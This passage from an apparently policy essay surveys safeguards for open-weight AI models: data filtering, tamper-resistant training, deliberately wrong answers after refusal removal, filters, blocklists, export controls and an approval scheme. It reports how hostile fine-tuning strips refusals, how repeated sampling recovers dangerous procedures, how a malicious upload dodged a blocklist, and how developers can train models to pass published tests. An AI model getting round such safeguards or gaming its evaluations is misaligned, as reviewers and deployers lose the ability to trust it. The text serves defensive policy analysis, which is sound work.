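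The factor of 7,000 measures how much the model failed to learn, not how hard it would be for an attacker to teach it. In a separate test of hostile fine-tuning, the filtered models were ten times more robust than models treated with a leading method for removing knowledge after training. The effect grew with model size, which is promising, but the largest model tested had only 1.8 billion weights.

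Filtering works less well for some harms than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field but doesn't durably prevent general tendencies such as toxic language. They also cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. Cybersecurity knowledge may be especially difficult to filter, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Removing everything useful for attacks might produce a model that is bad at programming.

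Results for specialised biology models are also mixed. *Evo 2*, a model of genetic sequences, was trained on data that excluded viruses infecting humans and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on the excluded viruses improved some of Evo 2's risky abilities, but that nobody knows how an unfiltered version would have performed. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) warns that attackers may be able to recover harmful abilities despite filtering.

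### Making refusals harder to remove

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's refusals survive later changes to its weights. Developers of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, however, outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

In one of the broadest independent tests, Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, to nine kinds of tampering and tried many settings for each. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 on how willing, specific and convincing they were, and counted only attacks that lowered the model's general knowledge score by no more than a tenth. Every model, defended or not, scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack on it.

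The most resistant defended model scored 0.12 lower than the undefended original. But its general knowledge score had fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack, so few people would want to use it. Tests of seven defences that the researchers applied themselves gave similarly poor results.

The defences did better against weaker attacks. When the researchers limited the fine-tuning to 64 steps and made only 2% of the examples harmful, one carefully adjusted defence cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Tamper-resistant training might therefore keep some firms from accidentally weakening a model's refusals, even if it can't stop someone who wants to remove them.

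Russinovich assumed that attackers will remove a model's refusals, and trained models to give confident but wrong answers to dangerous requests once that happens. In seven of eight models, between 51% and 90% of the answers then contained an error serious enough to make the procedure fail. Models without this training also made such errors after their refusals were removed, but 27 to 84 percentage points less often.

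An attacker can ask the same question repeatedly and look for agreement among the answers. With 64 answers to each question, this produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the questions put to one model, and for a higher share with some other models. If the attacker could check which answers were right, the figure for the first model rose to about 42%. The protection also fails if an unprotected version of the same model is already public.

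Wrong instructions can themselves be dangerous, for example by causing an explosion. Russinovich acknowledges that safe use would need closer control over the false answers. Deployers would also have to trust that behaviour a developer has deliberately hidden appears only when it should.

### Filters, monitoring and blocklists

A filter may catch a harmful answer that the hospital's model should have refused, and it restricts customers who try to misuse a service. But it works only while the deployer leaves it on, and a filter that reads only text won't stop malicious code hidden in the model's files.

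Filters also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to analyse its attacker's commands. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a day, ten of them harmful, and its filter catches 90% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Each day it will stop nine harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones. A hospital might accept this error rate if staff could quickly appeal to a person, but a security firm might not.

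Monitoring can reveal problems that tests missed, such as a hidden behaviour that somebody triggers months after approval. The deployer can then return to an earlier version. But logs of medical or legal conversations are sensitive, so monitoring creates a privacy risk.

Blocklists take little effort to run and interfere little with ordinary users. A company could block every model whose name or tags indicate missing safeguards, which would stop careless staff from choosing one. Blocklists work poorly against anyone trying to avoid them. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an account that published a fake model containing a password-stealing program. Five hours later, the account returned under a new name with another malicious upload, which drew no warning. That same day, Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved, and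 the security company JFrog found no sign of real victims. Fast removal worked in this case, but a blocklist of known files would not have included the second upload.

### Export controls

Governments could also restrict the hardware and hosting services that people need to run large models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

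The main recent example involved closed models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The episode shows that a government can cut off a hosted model quickly, but that many lawful users can lose access too. No company could have disabled weights that people had already downloaded.

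Controls on computing power would affect large and small models differently. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. Holding them in memory takes at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Restrictions on advanced chips might slow someone who wants to run Kimi K3, but they would not affect the many stripped models that run on a laptop.

An attacker can rent processors instead of buying them. A government could require cloud companies to check who their largest customers are, but checking what those customers run would be harder without inspecting private files. American export controls on weights would not affect Chinese models, because their developers publish them from China. For these models, the United States can control only hosting and chips.

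### A combined design

These measures fit together better than any of them works alone. One possible design has three parts:

1. Hospitals, banks, government agencies and other high-stakes deployers run only exact versions that reviewers have approved. The reviewers confirm where the files came from and test how they behave.
2. Anyone can submit a model for testing against published criteria, including individuals and small firms. The results apply to one set of files, and subsidies keep the basic test cheap.
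3. Everyone else remains free to run unlisted models, though laws against fraud, hacking and other harmful acts still apply.

Hubs would continue to remove malicious software and models openly marketed for crime, and developers would filter the most dangerous knowledge out of their training data. These two measures would provide most of the protection against malicious users, whom the approval rule would hardly affect.

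Under this design, the volunteer could keep sharing the 4-bit copy, and hobbyists could use it immediately, but a bank would have to wait for a review. The hospital could submit its fine-tuned model and repair it if it failed the refusal tests. The stripped copy would fail those tests, and reviewers would reject the tampered one because its publisher was not the developer it claimed to be.

People who favour a stricter rule will object that the design leaves thousands of stripped models available. On the invented figures used earlier, a general allowlist would avert about 27% of the harm from unlisted derivatives. If high-stakes deployers accounted for half the harm from accidents and deception, a rule limited to them would avert about 13%. A general ban would also add some friction for casual users. The case for the narrower rule is that it would spare hobbyists, researchers and small developers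 most of the burden, and that a ban would be very hard to enforce on private computers.

Others will object that an optional test may not stay optional, because insurers and large customers could start to require all developers to get approval. Small developers would then face much the same burden as under a general allowlist, and cheap tests would only reduce it. The government would also have to decide who counts as a high-stakes deployer. A large hospital clearly does, but a two-person clinic or a chatbot popular with teenagers is harder to classify.

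Developers can train a model to pass published tests without making it safer. Reviewers could publish the criteria and sample questions but keep the actual questions secret and replace them regularly. Requiring approval for each exact version can delay urgent repairs. If a developer fixes a serious flaw and the review takes a week, a hospital using the model has to run the flawed version for that week or switch the model off. An emergency procedure could let the hospital install the repaired version under close monitoring while the reviewers finish their tests.
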